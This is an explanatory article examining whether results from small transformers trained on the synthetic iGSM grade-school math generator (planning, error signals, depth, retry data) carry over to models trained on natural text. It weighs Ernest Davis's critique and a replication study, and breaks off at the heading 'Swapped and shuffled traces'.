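# Do findings from language models trained on synthetic math hold for models trained on natural text?

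## The synthetic math studies and the question of transfer

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Almost all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each recompute a long list of numbers, called the internal state, at every token position. Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of text, mainly web pages, books and code, to set its weights, the numbers the network learns in training. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, more selective set of examples, such as worked solutions to math problems. Given a math problem, such a model usually writes out solution steps, called the trace or chain of thought, before its answer.

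It is hard to find out how a large language model gets from a problem to its answer, partly because outsiders do not know what it was trained on. For *Physics of Language Models*, Part 2.1, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers from scratch on only computer-generated grade-school math problems, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. Their models appeared to plan a solution before writing its first step, to carry internal signs of their own errors, and to need many layers for long problems. Experiments on these small models alone cannot settle whether the same is true of large models trained on natural text.

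### Why train on generated problems

Ye and colleagues give two reasons not to study math reasoning by testing an existing model on GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of about 8,500 grade-school word problems. First, pretraining text comes mostly from the public internet and may contain the test problems, or the same problems with different numbers, so researchers can't tell from a right answer whether the model reasoned or recalled the solution. Second, the GSM8K training set has only 7,500 problems, far too few to train a model from scratch, and if researchers ask GPT-4 (OpenAI's leading model at the time) to write more, the new problems may follow the same few solution patterns.

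Ye and colleagues dealt with both worries by building iGSM, a generator that can produce an unlimited supply of problems in the style of GSM8K. A solution's template is what remains after its numbers, names and wording are removed. They estimate that there are at least 7 billion templates for problems that take 15 operations and at least 90 trillion for those that take 21. Their standard network has only around 100 million weights, so it cannot store them all. They also gave each template a numerical fingerprint, then trained on some fingerprints and tested on the others, so no test problem shares its template with a training problem. This is a very strong guarantee against memorized solutions, and probably nobody could give it for a model pretrained on web text. However, the network could still learn shortcuts that work on everything the generator produces and on little else.

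The control also limits what iGSM covers. iGSM leaves out common sense (for example, that a burning candle gets shorter) and difficult arithmetic, and it builds its English from a few fixed sentence patterns. The remaining task is to work out which quantities depend on which, and in what order to compute them.

### One problem from iGSM

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a later study that trained its own models on iGSM, uses a short example, given here in plain English. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees. Each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the gut, and the numbers aren't anatomically realistic). Each estuary has 2 walruses. Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea. How many organs does a salt marsh have?

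The named quantities in such a problem are called its parameters, a word that machine-learning papers also use for a network's weights. A dependency graph is a diagram with an arrow from each parameter to every parameter whose calculation uses it. For each parameter, the second column below lists where the incoming arrows start.

| Quantity | Computed from | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
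| Ilea per manatee | given | 18 | 18 |
| Manatees per salt marsh | ilea per manatee | 3 + 18 | 21 |
| Salivary glands per manatee | manatees per salt marsh | copy | 21 |
| Organs per manatee | salivary glands and ilea per manatee | 21 + 18 = 39 | 16 |
| Organs per salt marsh | manatees per salt marsh, organs per manatee | 21 × 16 = 336 | 14 |
| Walruses per estuary | given | not needed | 2 |

The last two calculations look wrong because all arithmetic in iGSM is modulo 23, which keeps only the remainder after division by 23. So 39 becomes 16, and 336, which is 14 times 23 plus 14, becomes 14. Every value is then a whole number from 0 to 22, and even a small network can memorize the multiplication table, so a model's failures are unlikely to come from the arithmetic. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025) add in the conference version of *Physics of Language Models*, Part 2.1, that their conclusions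 hold with a larger modulus such as 2003.

The walruses are a distractor. The answer depends on the other five quantities, called the necessary parameters, and a trace that computes only these five is a minimal trace. Two of the five don't appear in the problem's statements. To get the organs per manatee, a model has to add ilea and salivary glands, so it must have learned that both count as organs. The generator draws its names from fixed hierarchies with about 100 items in each category, and a model can learn these hierarchies only by seeing many problems.

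A problem's length, op, is the number of arithmetic operations in its shortest solution. A quantity with *t* incoming arrows counts as max(1, *t* − 1) operations, where a constant written into the problem, like the 3 above, has its own arrow. Stating a given number or copying a value therefore counts as one operation, and so does each addition or multiplication of two numbers. Each of the five necessary quantities here has at most two arrows and so counts as one operation, which gives op = 5.

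Because the generator keeps the graph, a program can check the whole trace, not only the final answer. Puduppully and colleagues describe a program that confirms that each step uses only quantities defined earlier, that these are the inputs specified in the graph, that the arithmetic is correct modulo 23, and that the trace ends at the quantity to be found. No comparable check exists for the free-form solutions of a model trained on natural text, so a person or another model has to judge the steps.

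### The standard setting

Most of the experiments train a version of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, with a newer method of encoding word positions. It has 12 layers and about 124 million weights, which is tiny by present standards. Each training example in these experiments is a problem followed by its minimal trace and answer, and the generator makes new examples during training.

Ye and colleagues use two difficulty levels. At the medium level, the training problems state up to 20 quantities and have op of at most 15, and the tests go up to op = 23. At the hard level, the problems state up to 28 quantities, training stops at op = 21, and the tests go up to op = 32. Tests beyond the training limit are out of distribution, meaning that they pose a kind of problem absent from training, in this case one with a longer solution. Ye and colleagues kept the test problems close to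 the training problems in number of tokens, so the added difficulty comes almost entirely from the reasoning rather than the amount of text. A second kind of out-of-distribution test replaces the question in a finished problem with one about another of its quantities. For example, the marsh problem might instead ask for the salivary glands per manatee, which would make the two organ totals unnecessary.

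When the question comes after the problem text, the medium-level model solves 99.1% of problems at op = 15 and 76.8% at op = 23. The hard-level model solves 99.4% at op = 21 and 82.8% at op = 32. A solution counts only if every step is correct. Ye and colleagues treat the results beyond the training range as the main evidence that the models learned a reasoning skill and did not memorize templates.

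That evidence looks weaker in replication. Puduppully and colleagues followed the medium-level recipe and matched the result at op = 15 (98.3%, by the same strict count), but at op = 23 their main model reached only 39.7%, about half the original figure. Doubling the training raised it to 41.3%. Two runs of the same recipe also differed by ten percentage points in final-answer accuracy at op = 23. So the near-perfect accuracy within the training range seems reliable, but the exact accuracy beyond it probably isn't. The replicated model still solves many problems longer than any it trained on.

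### The findings whose transfer is in question

Ye and colleagues' first conclusion is that the models plan ahead. On ordinary test problems, the models almost always write minimal traces, even beyond the training range. Ye and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that test whether a model's internal states carry a given piece of information. The probes could identify all the necessary parameters before the model wrote its first step.

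The models' most common mistake is to start computing a quantity before its inputs are available. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 2.2, found that once a model has named such a quantity, a probe can often detect from its internal state that the quantity can't be computed yet, even though the model was trained only on correct solutions.

After error detection, Part 2.2 covers error correction. Ye and colleagues inserted wrong steps into the training solutions, each followed immediately by its correction, and called the result retry data. Models pretrained on retry data solved more problems than models pretrained on the same number of tokens of error-free text. In one of the hardest tests, accuracy rose from 78% to 94%. A model pretrained on error-free text did not improve comparably when it was fine-tuned on retry data by adjusting only a small set of added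 weights.

The last finding is that, at a similar number of weights, models with more layers solve longer problems. Ye and colleagues found that a narrow 20-layer model clearly outperformed a wide 4-layer model about twice its size. They suggest that the model plans layer by layer, so it needs more layers to handle quantities many steps away from the question. They argue that writing out a trace does not remove this need, because the model must still work out which step comes first.

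### What the researchers claim about other models

External validity is the degree to which a finding from one setting holds in another. Here the first setting is synthetic models, which are trained from scratch only on generated problems. The second is natural-text models, which are pretrained mainly on web pages, books and code, regardless of what their developers add later. A finding can be correct for synthetic models and still have little external validity for natural-text models.

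In the introduction to Part 2.1, Ye and colleagues write that they "refrain from overstating that our findings directly apply to foundation models like GPT-4". In the conclusion, they write that their findings "do connect to practice". Both sentences also appear in the 2025 conference version. They are compatible, since findings can connect to practice without applying directly to models like GPT-4, but a reader who remembers only the second will believe a much stronger claim than the evidence supports.

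The evidence for the connection is a small experiment on GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, OpenAI's models of spring 2024. Ye and colleagues gave them medium-level problems in a simplified form, with arithmetic modulo 5, a small fixed vocabulary and five solved examples in the prompt. The conference version reports scores on 30 problems at each length (op). GPT-4o solved 21 at op = 10 and 15 at op = 11, and its accuracy stayed between 37% and 57% from there to op = 20. Always answering zero would have scored a little over 30%. In the failed solutions that Ye and colleagues print, the models made two kinds of mistake that the small models also make. They computed quantities that the question did not need, or started on quantities whose inputs were missing.

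This resemblance is weak evidence that the models share an internal process. Because iGSM problems use trivial arithmetic and a fixed vocabulary, a solver that makes a mistake will usually do so by choosing a quantity that is irrelevant or cannot be computed yet, however it works internally. The comparison also tests GPT-4 on iGSM's synthetic problems, so it provides little evidence about how such a model handles problems in ordinary prose.

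Ye and colleagues' second argument is that future models will probably rely on synthetic math data, perhaps produced by having an existing model rewrite iGSM problems in more natural language. They grant that iGSM may be very different from the text used to train current models. If they are right about future training data, the two settings would become more alike. It would still be unclear whether a model trained on such problems among trillions of other tokens learns to solve them in the same way as a model trained only on them.

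In Part 2.2, Ye and colleagues present their work as an attempt to predict what future models will need, and do not claim that their generated problems can directly help to build those models. But they "strongly discourage" developers from using fine-tuning to teach error correction, and recommend putting mistakes and corrections into the pretraining data. The value of this advice depends on how well the experimental results hold for models trained on natural text.

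Puduppully and colleagues, whose results are mostly evidence against the planning interpretation, also call their own models too small and synthetic to justify direct extrapolation to frontier systems. This caution applies to negative results too, so a failure of the planning claim in a 124-million-weight network would not show that large models do not plan.

GPT-4's weights are not public, so Ye and colleagues could compare only its written output with that of their own models. The findings about planning and error signals concern internal states, and checking them in a model trained on natural text requires one whose weights are public.

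## Stating the claim and comparing the generated problems with natural math text

Whether a finding holds for models trained on natural text depends on which claim one draws from it. The iGSM experiments could support at least four kinds of claim, and each needs different evidence before anyone applies it to a large model.

### Four kinds of claim

A possibility claim holds that a transformer can learn something, such as leaving unneeded quantities out of a trace. A single working example proves it, so strange training data does little to weaken the claim. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, criticizes almost everything else in Part 2.1 but grants this point. In *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models* (2024), he writes that if the small system does something, a large language model "might be able to do it". Possibility claims transfer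 easily because they leave open whether ordinary pretraining ever produces the skill.

A descriptive claim is about what the models people use do, so only measurements on models trained on natural text can support it. To support such a claim about planning, someone has to train probes on an open model (one with public weights). Preferably, they also alter the model's internal states and check whether the trace changes, since a probe can find information that the model never uses.

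A design claim is that one architecture beats another, for example that a deep, narrow model beats a shallow, wide one of similar size. Only the ranking has to transfer, not the exact accuracies. Testing the ranking requires pretraining each design on natural text with the same budget. Allen-Zhu (2025) does this in a later paper of the same series, *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.1, for Canon layers, a light component that mixes each token's internal state with those of the three tokens before it. Allen-Zhu tests them on synthetic tasks and in pretraining runs of a size that academic groups can afford, and suggests that the synthetic tasks may even predict how future architectures will behave.

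A recipe claim is a claim that developers should train their models in a certain way. It needs the most evidence because the recipe has to improve the model developers are actually building, beat whatever else they could have done with the same training budget, and leave the model's other abilities intact. An experiment with one task and one type of data can't test the last two conditions.

| Finding | What the iGSM experiments support | Wider claim in question |
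|---|---|---|
| Minimal traces, and early information about the necessary parameters | Possibility | Descriptive: large models plan before they write |
| Internal signs of errors | Possibility | Descriptive: large models register their own errors |
| More layers help with long problems | Design, for small models on iGSM | Design, for large models on natural text |
| Retry data in pretraining raises accuracy | Recipe, for iGSM | Recipe, for developers of large models |

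Ye and colleagues don't always keep these claims apart. Their papers mostly describe experiments on small models, but on their conference poster for Part 2.1 they write that "LLMs" (large language models) compute the shortest solution mentally, and on the poster for Part 2.2 that an LLM often "knows" it has made a mistake. A 2024 tutorial on the series aims, according to its abstract, to find "universal laws of all LLMs". Read literally, these are descriptive claims, and the experiments behind them used networks with about 100 million weights.

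The poster for Part 2.1 also presents the depth result as a refutation of OpenAI's scaling law, a formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size. "Refutation" is too strong, because the two results could both be true. Ye and colleagues point out in a footnote to the paper that math reasoning makes up a tiny fraction of ordinary pretraining data, so an effect of depth on math might not show up in the average error.

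The recipe claim is the boldest. According to the Part 2.2 poster, a model "must" have mistakes in its pretraining data to learn error correction. On iGSM, pretraining on data with mistakes worked better than the alternatives Ye and colleagues tried, which is a good reason to test it elsewhere.

### Betty's wallet as a dependency graph

Ye and colleagues introduce iGSM with a problem from GSM8K. Betty is saving for a wallet that costs 100 dollars and has half the money she needs. Her parents give her 15 dollars and her grandparents give twice as much as her parents. How much more does she need?

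One can write this problem as a dependency graph. The last column shows what happens to each value under iGSM's arithmetic.

| Quantity | Computed from | Value | Value modulo 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the wallet | given | 100 | 8 |
| Betty's savings | price | 50 | 4 |
| Parents' gift | given | 15 | 15 |
| Grandparents' gift | parents' gift | 30 | 7 |
| Money still missing | all four above | 5 | 5 |

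The first four quantities count as one operation each. The last has four incoming arrows and counts as three, so op = 7, the same length as the easy example Ye and colleagues print. The graph keeps the order of the calculation (the grandparents' gift has to be calculated after the parents' gift) but loses much of the other information in the problem.

Arithmetic modulo 23 doesn't preserve which quantities are larger. The grandparents gave twice as much as the parents, but modulo 23 their 30 dollars become 7, which is less than the parents' 15. iGSM also has no halves, so a generated version would have to multiply the price by 12 instead. This is the same as halving modulo 23, because 2 × 12 = 24, which leaves a remainder of 1.

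It also loses the inference that makes this a word problem. The original doesn't give a rule for calculating the missing money, so the reader has to know that gifts add to savings and that one subtracts the total from the price. An iGSM problem would state that rule. According to the generator's pseudocode, which Davis reprints, a sentence can give the sum or difference of two quantities, but for three or more it can give only the sum. The rule would therefore need two sentences, one defining Betty's total and another defining the missing money as the price minus that total.

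In the story, Betty's money grows from 50 to 65 to 95 dollars as she receives gifts. The graph cannot represent one quantity with three successive values.

A natural problem can also have more than one correct graph, which matters more for anyone who wants to test natural-text models. In the example above, Betty has half of what she needs, so she lacks the other 50, and a solver can subtract the gifts from that 50 without mentioning her savings. This version has op = 6. In iGSM, the generator draws the graph first and then writes the problem from it, so each problem has one graph and one op. For a natural problem, a person has to choose the graph, and the choice affects which quantities count as necessary and how long the problem is.

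Finally, every quantity in Betty's problem is necessary. A trace that computes everything is also the minimal trace, so we can't tell from a model's solution whether it would have left out an irrelevant quantity. Testing this requires problems with distractors, and GSM8K has some. In one that Davis quotes, Mrs. Lim milks her cows twice a day, and the solver has to see that "twice" is irrelevant to the calculation.

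### Which differences threaten which findings

iGSM's sentence templates make the dependency graph easy to read, because each sentence defines one quantity and names in full the quantities that its rule uses. In GSM8K problems, the reader has to work out what pronouns and phrases like "for that purpose" refer to. This difference mainly raises doubt about whether the findings on early information hold for natural text. In a model trained on synthetic problems, probes find the dependencies right after the problem text. A model trained on natural text might need its first layers to work out the references, or might leave part of that work until it writes the trace.

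The meaningless quantities are another reason the planning claim may not hold for natural text. One of the printed problems subtracts the grapes in each Parmesan cheese from the number of Fresh Market stores in a college district. Such names give no hint about which quantities matter, so a model has to follow the dependencies. In an ordinary problem, a question about revenue suggests looking for a price and an amount sold. A natural-text model could therefore pick the right numbers by association and write the same minimal trace without planning. In the conference version, Ye and colleagues also specify that a total an iGSM problem never mentions is zero by default, whereas readers of ordinary text would treat it as unknown or fill it in from general knowledge.

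The use of arithmetic modulo 23 matters most for the error findings. In ordinary arithmetic, a negative number of cookies or a price in the billions shows that something went wrong. Modulo 23, all values from 0 to 22 are equally plausible, and Davis notes that no ordering of the numbers fits the arithmetic in the usual way. A larger modulus such as 2003 makes the calculations harder but doesn't restore the order. Models trained on natural text also make calculation mistakes, which iGSM nearly rules out. An internal error signal in these models might therefore respond to implausible sizes or bad arithmetic, and have little to do with whether a quantity's inputs are available.

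Leaving out common sense affects the design and recipe claims. A model trained on synthetic problems mostly fails at following a long graph, but one trained on natural text can fail earlier, while building the graph from the story. If most of its errors arise there, extra layers or retry data could work as they do on iGSM and still barely raise its accuracy on real problems.

Quantities that change over time are harder to probe for. Each iGSM quantity has a single fixed value, so a researcher can ask whether the model has already computed it, or could compute it next. Mrs. Lim's stock of milk, by contrast, changes several times in a day. A researcher could treat each moment as a separate quantity, but would have to decide by hand how many moments there are. The planning and error findings may well hold for such problems, but the labels needed to train a probe would depend partly on judgment.

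The fixed solution format probably weakens the planning claim the most. Each step in a training solution names a necessary quantity, gives it a letter and computes it. Only the order of the steps and the choice of letters vary freely. Ye and colleagues found that accuracy was higher when a step named its quantity before doing the intermediate calculations, so even a small change of format matters. No training solution in the standard setting contains an unneeded step, so a model that writes minimal solutions matches its examples. Only experiments that alter the training solutions can show how much of the model's behavior depends on their format.

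Format matters for the other findings too. The comparison models in Part 2.2 were trained on text with no corrected errors. Web text surely contains many corrections, so adding more might help a natural-text model less. On depth, Ye and colleagues concede that a model would need fewer layers if its training solutions spelled out the planning.

Models trained on synthetic math also get unlimited fresh examples of a single task. Ye and colleagues conclude that models can learn to reason backward from the question without any examples of such reasoning, provided the data is abundant. They also cite earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li, who found that models needed a large number of training examples to do even single-step calculations on memorized facts without writing out their reasoning. A natural-text model may get too little practice at tracking dependencies to learn the same method, or it could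 get plenty, since computer code is full of quantities that depend on one another. This uncertainty affects every descriptive claim. The recipe claim also involves a tradeoff, because retry data in a real pretraining run takes the place of other data.

The small size of the models doesn't weaken the possibility claims. If 124 million weights are enough to learn a skill, size alone shouldn't stop a larger model from learning it. The design claim is less secure, because Ye and colleagues' depth experiments compared models with 4 to 20 layers at only two sizes, one about twice the other. We can't tell from this range whether depth still matters once every model being compared has many more layers than the problems require. The exact architecture is less of a concern, because a Llama-type network (Llama is Meta's family of open models) performed about as well as GPT-2 at the same size.

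### Davis's review and the count of templates

Davis dated his review 3 August 2024, three days after Part 2.1. He complains that the problems are nonsense, the sentences all have the same structure, and the arithmetic has no connection to the world. He argues that nothing can be learned about real word problems from a universe where 7 children who each have 20 cookies have 2 cookies in total. He concludes that the experiments are "almost entirely irrelevant" to what large language models can do in elementary math.

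He makes one exception, for the finding that models write minimal traces, which seems to him well supported, accurately stated and rather interesting. He then treats early planning as merely a consequence of that finding, on the grounds that a system could not reliably write the shortest solution without first working out all of it. This doesn't seem to follow, because to stay minimal a model only has to find, at each step, one necessary quantity whose inputs are ready. It doesn't need the full list of necessary quantities before it starts, so the probe results would add to the finding about minimal traces if they hold up.

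He is also unimpressed by the high accuracy, because there are only 1,587 possible additions, subtractions and multiplications modulo 23 (529 of each) and very few sentence forms. In his view, the longer test problems are out of distribution only in a technical sense, since they differ from the training problems only in length. The failed part of the replication by Puduppully and colleagues is evidence against this view. Their model solved almost every problem at the longest training length but fewer than half at op = 23, so a transformer can master the arithmetic and the sentence forms and still fail on many longer problems.

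The sharpest disagreement is about diversity. Ye and colleagues call their data highly diverse, citing their figure of at least 7 billion solution templates for problems with 15 operations. Davis calls this the exact reverse of the truth. He argues that 7 billion is a small number when there are 15 elements to combine, because it corresponds to only about 3.9 choices per element.

Davis's figure of 3.9 choices per step should be about 4.5. If each of 15 steps offers *b* choices, there are *b*¹⁵ combinations, so *b* is the 15th root of 7 billion. Davis may have dropped a factor of ten, since 3.9 is the 15th root of 700 million. For the hard problems, *b* is the 21st root of 90 trillion, or about 4.6. The correction barely affects his argument, since 4.5 choices per step is still few.

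A bigger problem is that 7 billion is a lower bound. Ye and colleagues got it from the birthday paradox, the fact that repeats turn up surprisingly early in a random sample. If *M* randomly generated problems all have different templates, there are probably at least on the order of *M*² templates in total. About 80,000 problems without a repeat would be enough to support a figure of 7 billion. The true number could be much higher, so 4.5 is only a lower bound on the choices per step.

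Davis also compares a count of calculation structures with a count of wordings. He contrasts the 7 billion with the number of meaningful 15-word English sentences, which he puts above 10⁵⁰, or more than 2,000 choices per word. But Ye and colleagues remove the wording before they count. They replace every number with zero, rename the letters in order of appearance, and reduce each quantity's name to its type, which records only whether the problem can state the quantity directly or the model has to derive it. Only the structure of the calculation remains. Counting wordings would make iGSM look enormous too, since just reordering 20 sentences gives about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ versions of a single problem without making the language more diverse.

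iGSM is far more varied than GSM8K in solution structure, since GSM8K's roughly 8,000 problems can't have more than 8,000 templates, but it is far less varied in language. The number of templates in iGSM supports the argument against memorization, and Davis's objection does not refute it. His criticism is correct about transfer to natural text, where linguistic variety matters more.

### Whether the small networks are language models

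Davis also says the trained system is "not a language model at all". He defines a large language model as a transformer trained on a very large body of highly diverse text. In his view, a network trained only on arithmetic relations among meaningless quantities, written in half a dozen sentence patterns, is hardly closer to GPT-2 than a 1990s k-gram model is. A k-gram model predicts each word from counts of short word sequences.

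This is weak as a point about terminology. Researchers commonly use "language model" for any system that predicts the next token, including k-gram models. Davis also puts the vocabulary at a few hundred words, which looks too low because the generator has 16 categories with around 100 names each, though even that larger vocabulary is a tiny part of English.

His underlying point is much stronger. He argues that training data shapes a system's abilities at least as much as architecture does, so sharing an architecture with GPT-2 is no reason to expect the same behavior. Anyone who wants to go from claiming that language models can do something to claiming that they actually do it has to answer this objection. The posters invite it by calling the small networks "LLMs" without qualification.

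### Replies to the objections

Ye and colleagues don't cite Davis's review in the 2025 conference version, so the available replies to it come from the reasons they state and from Davis, who anticipated one reply. They say the full paper went through the conference's peer review, but the published version is an extended abstract that leaves out the technical details on planning, errors and depth. It does link to public code, which partly addresses Davis's complaint that they had not published their dataset.

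Control over contamination is the best reason for using generated data. Davis lists contamination among the reasons high scores on the standard benchmarks are hard to interpret. But it doesn't justify the particular data that Ye and colleagues generated. Davis points out that a generator could first give every quantity a plausible value, say between 1 and 50, and then write relations that fit those values. The numbers would stay small in ordinary arithmetic, the sentences could be idiomatic, and Ye and colleagues would still have kept their training and test templates separate.

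Davis says that such a generator would not be hard to write, but he may be underestimating the work. Producing idiomatic English from handwritten templates would require more of them, and the text would still be templated. Researchers could instead have an existing language model turn each generated problem into prose, then translate the prose back to check that the answer stays the same. This would produce more natural text, but the rewriting model would introduce its own patterns, and the researchers would no longer know exactly what their data contained.

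Davis also expects the reply that he has missed the point. He says the project's website places the work in the tradition of Tycho Brahe, Kepler and Newton, who studied nature under idealized conditions or looked for simple laws in careful observations. On this view, the problems are deliberately unrealistic, like a frictionless plane in mechanics.

The analogy supports the method better than the conclusions. Physicists can leave friction out because they know how to put it back in and calculate the difference. Nobody has a comparable correction for common sense or varied language, so nobody can say how much the iGSM results would change if the problems included them. An essay that uses the same analogy, *Physics of AI Requires Mindset Shifts*, places today's AI development largely at Tycho's stage of experiment and observation, well short of general laws. A forum post, *thoughts on learning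 mechanics*, reports a list of evidence for a physics-like theory of how networks learn. The list separates idealized settings that give intuition about realistic systems from universal behaviors that many systems share. iGSM can supply such intuition, but to show that a behavior is universal, researchers would have to find it in models trained on quite different data.

Ye and colleagues reply to doubts about their data by saying that they expect future models to train on synthetic math. That expectation would help the recipe claim most, because if developers are going to add generated problems anyway, experiments on generated problems are relevant to how they should write them. It doesn't support a descriptive claim about existing models.

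Davis responds to the appeal to idealization by arguing that abstract equations would then have worked just as well. If neither natural language nor real-world meaning matters, he asks, why not train on equations modulo 23? He adds that he would not have written his critique if the paper had been presented as a study of transformers on systems of arithmetic constraints.

Ye and colleagues gave a partial answer in Part 2.1. The named hierarchies add a step that a plain list of equations lacks. Solving the marsh problem, for example, requires the fact that ilea and salivary glands are organs.

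However, the step doesn't depend on English. A generator could assign arbitrary symbols to hidden classes, which the model would have to learn over many problems. A transformer trained from scratch has no prior knowledge of what an organ is, so "salivary gland" is already an arbitrary symbol to it. The familiar names therefore make the problems look more like GSM8K to a reader than they are for the model.

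## Checking whether the findings survive changes to the generated data

Researchers can test some of these doubts without a large model by changing one feature of the data generator, training the same small network again and checking whether the finding remains. If it disappears, the finding depended on that feature, and there is little reason to expect it in models whose training text lacks the feature.

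This test takes less compute than any other because the models are so small. Training at the medium level takes 100,000 steps, each on 512 sequences of 768 tokens, or about 39 billion tokens. Puduppully and colleagues trained more than a dozen such models, most of which differ only in the traces used to train them.

### One clean universe

The main reason to vary the data is that the iGSM results come from a single problem generator. Every problem follows the same hidden rules, no statement is false or ambiguous, and no training solution in the standard setting contains a mistake. Generating more problems doesn't help, because they come from the same generator. If it has a regularity that its makers overlooked, the test problems have it too, and a model that exploits it can score as well as one that reasons.

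Ye and colleagues used two difficulty levels and also trained models on problems that put the question first. A 12-layer model scored 77.9% at op = 23 with either order. Other features of the training data stayed the same. All the stories come from four hierarchies, which run from districts to ingredients, zoos to bones, schools to stationery, and ecosystems to cells. The names in test problems come from the same lists as those in training problems.

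Varying such features can expose a fragile finding much more easily than it can confirm a robust one. A finding that survives a change of names may still fail on natural text, which differs from iGSM in many ways at once. Some of these differences, such as ambiguity, are hard to reproduce in generated data. A finding that fails in a small network may also still hold in large models.

### How far the original accuracy replicates

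Before changing the data, it helps to know how much the results vary when the data stays the same. The table shows the percentage of solutions in which every step is correct for the original medium-level model and for two models that Puduppully and colleagues trained on the same kind of data.

| op | Original | Replication | Replication, trained twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 99.1 | 98.3 | 99.6 |
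| 20 | 91.8 | 77.0 | 83.9 |
| 21 | 87.9 | 68.1 | 73.6 |
| 22 | 84.0 | 53.2 | 57.3 |
| 23 | 76.8 | 39.7 | 41.3 |

At op = 23, Puduppully and colleagues' replication falls 37 points short of the 77.9% in Part 2.1 when only solutions with every step correct are counted. Their headline accuracy of 58.0% makes the gap look like about 20 points because it counts every correct final answer. The 77.9% is also the best result from two training runs and two ways of generating the solution, but this selection seems to have added only about a point, since Ye and colleagues report 76.8% elsewhere for the same kind of model.

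Chance in the choice of test problems can't explain the 37-point gap, because each figure is based on 4,096 problems and has a standard error of less than one percentage point. Chance in training matters more, but two runs of the same recipe differed by only ten points, and Puduppully and colleagues don't explain the rest of the gap. Two runs are too few to show how much results can vary by chance, and an undocumented difference in training could also be responsible.

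### Correct answers with invalid traces

The gap between 58.0% and 39.7% consists of problems that the replicated model answered correctly but with an invalid trace. Such cases are rare within the training range. They make up 0.5% of correct answers at op = 15, 7.5% at op = 20 and 31.6% at op = 23. The share at op = 23 varied less across runs than accuracy did. It was 32% in the second run and 29% in the run with doubled training.

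There were 750 correct answers with invalid traces at op = 23. The program could not parse 352 of these traces, for example because a step used a letter that no earlier step had defined. Another 384 were well formed and arithmetically correct, and only a comparison with the dependency graph revealed the error, which was nearly always a step that used the wrong quantity. None of the 750 traces failed because of an arithmetic mistake.

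When the answers were still correct, it was mostly by coincidence. In 234 cases the wrong step produced the right value, usually because the wrong quantity happened to equal the right one, and in 119 a later multiplication by zero removed the error. In one printed example, the model should add 7 to the number of organs in an owl but adds it to the number of cells. Both numbers are zero, so the result is the same.

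These coincidences arise partly from the generator. With only 23 possible values, two quantities often match, and zeros are so common that about 15% of problems have zero as their answer. In ordinary arithmetic, a wrong input would usually make the result wrong. The 31.6% figure therefore has the same weakness as the findings it is used to question, because it comes from a single synthetic setup. Puduppully and colleagues kept the modulus at 23 throughout, so we can't tell from their experiments how much the share would fall with a larger modulus.

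### Whether minimal traces are evidence of planning

Ye and colleagues interpreted minimal traces as a sign that the model plans, since producing one requires working out which quantities to leave out. Puduppully and colleagues tested this by replacing the minimal training traces with traces that compute every quantity in the problem, in a random order that places each quantity after those it depends on.

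The standard model wrote minimal traces for 99.9% of problems at op = 15, and the retrained model for 40.2%. The 40.2% overstates how often the retrained model left out unnecessary steps, because 37.8% of the problems contained nothing that could be left out. When a problem did include something unnecessary, the retrained model almost always computed it. The standard models write short solutions because their training examples were short.

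This does limited damage to the planning claim, because the problems don't label which quantities are necessary and a model that imitates minimal solutions still has to identify them. The experiment refutes only the idea that a model would choose the shortest solution without being shown examples of such solutions.

The result from a mixed training set supports the same conclusion. When 90% of the training traces computed everything and 10% were minimal, 73.9% of the model's traces at op = 15 were minimal. Excluding problems with nothing to omit, the share was roughly 58%, still far above the 10% in training. The decoding method may explain the difference. The model always wrote its most likely next token, and a necessary quantity can come next in both kinds of training trace, while an unneeded one can come next only in traces that compute everything. But this would favor necessary quantities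 only if the model could tell them apart from the others.

Training on full traces also improved accuracy on longer problems. Two models trained this way got 68.7% and 67.0% of final answers right at op = 23, compared with 58.0% and 47.3% for the two standard runs, although the full-trace models did worse at op = 15. The ability to go beyond the training range therefore doesn't depend on minimal traces. A trace that computes everything is longer, so the full-trace models had probably been trained on longer solutions than op alone suggests, which may explain their higher accuracy at op = 23.

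A second objection is that a model could solve the problems without using the question and still appear to select only what the question needs. Puduppully and colleagues point out that every training problem asks for a quantity on which nothing else depends, such as the number of organs per salt marsh in the marsh problem. A model could therefore simply compute toward the end of the main chain. It would still have to separate the main chain from the distractors, because nothing depends on the walruses per estuary either.

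To test for the shortcut, they gave the standard model two kinds of altered problem. Widened problems contain more sentences irrelevant to the question, typically 6 to 11. Re-asked problems, as in Part 2.1, keep the text but change which of its quantities the model must find. The table shows the results for problems generated with op = 20.

| Problem text | Question | Correct answers (%) | Correct answers with an unneeded step (%) |
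|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Original | 84.5 | 0.4 |
| Standard | Re-asked | 86.9 | 3.7 |
| Widened | Original | 67.6 | 1.3 |
| Widened | Re-asked | 76.3 | 9.6 |

Widening alone barely affected minimality, though it lowered accuracy. Re-asking had a larger effect, and Puduppully and colleagues conclude that minimality fails. That seems too strong, because over 90% of the correct solutions to re-asked problems still had no unneeded steps. A model that ignored the question would have computed unneeded steps in most of them.

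However, 89–97% of the unneeded quantities the model computed were on the chain of steps to the original question's answer, though that chain held only 18–28% of the unneeded quantities available. If someone changes the question in the marsh problem to salivary glands per manatee, the model tends to go on to compute the two organ totals but almost never computes the walrus quantities. It apparently uses the question most of the time but sometimes finishes the original chain out of habit.

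Ye and colleagues had found a similar number of extra steps. Their medium-level model computed 0.12 unneeded quantities per correct solution on re-asked problems at op = 20, compared with 0.18 in the replication. They attributed these steps to errors in the model's internal planning. Both explanations could be right, since a habit of finishing the chain might cause the planning errors.

The obvious next experiment is to train a model on questions about any quantity in the graph. Puduppully and colleagues asked such questions only at test time, so their model had never been trained on a question about the middle of a chain. If the extra steps disappeared after such training, they would be a product of iGSM's narrow questions and a poor guide to models trained on natural text, which includes many kinds of questions.

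Minimal traces are therefore weak evidence of planning when taken alone, and the case for a complete early plan rests on the probes.

### Swapped and shuffled traces

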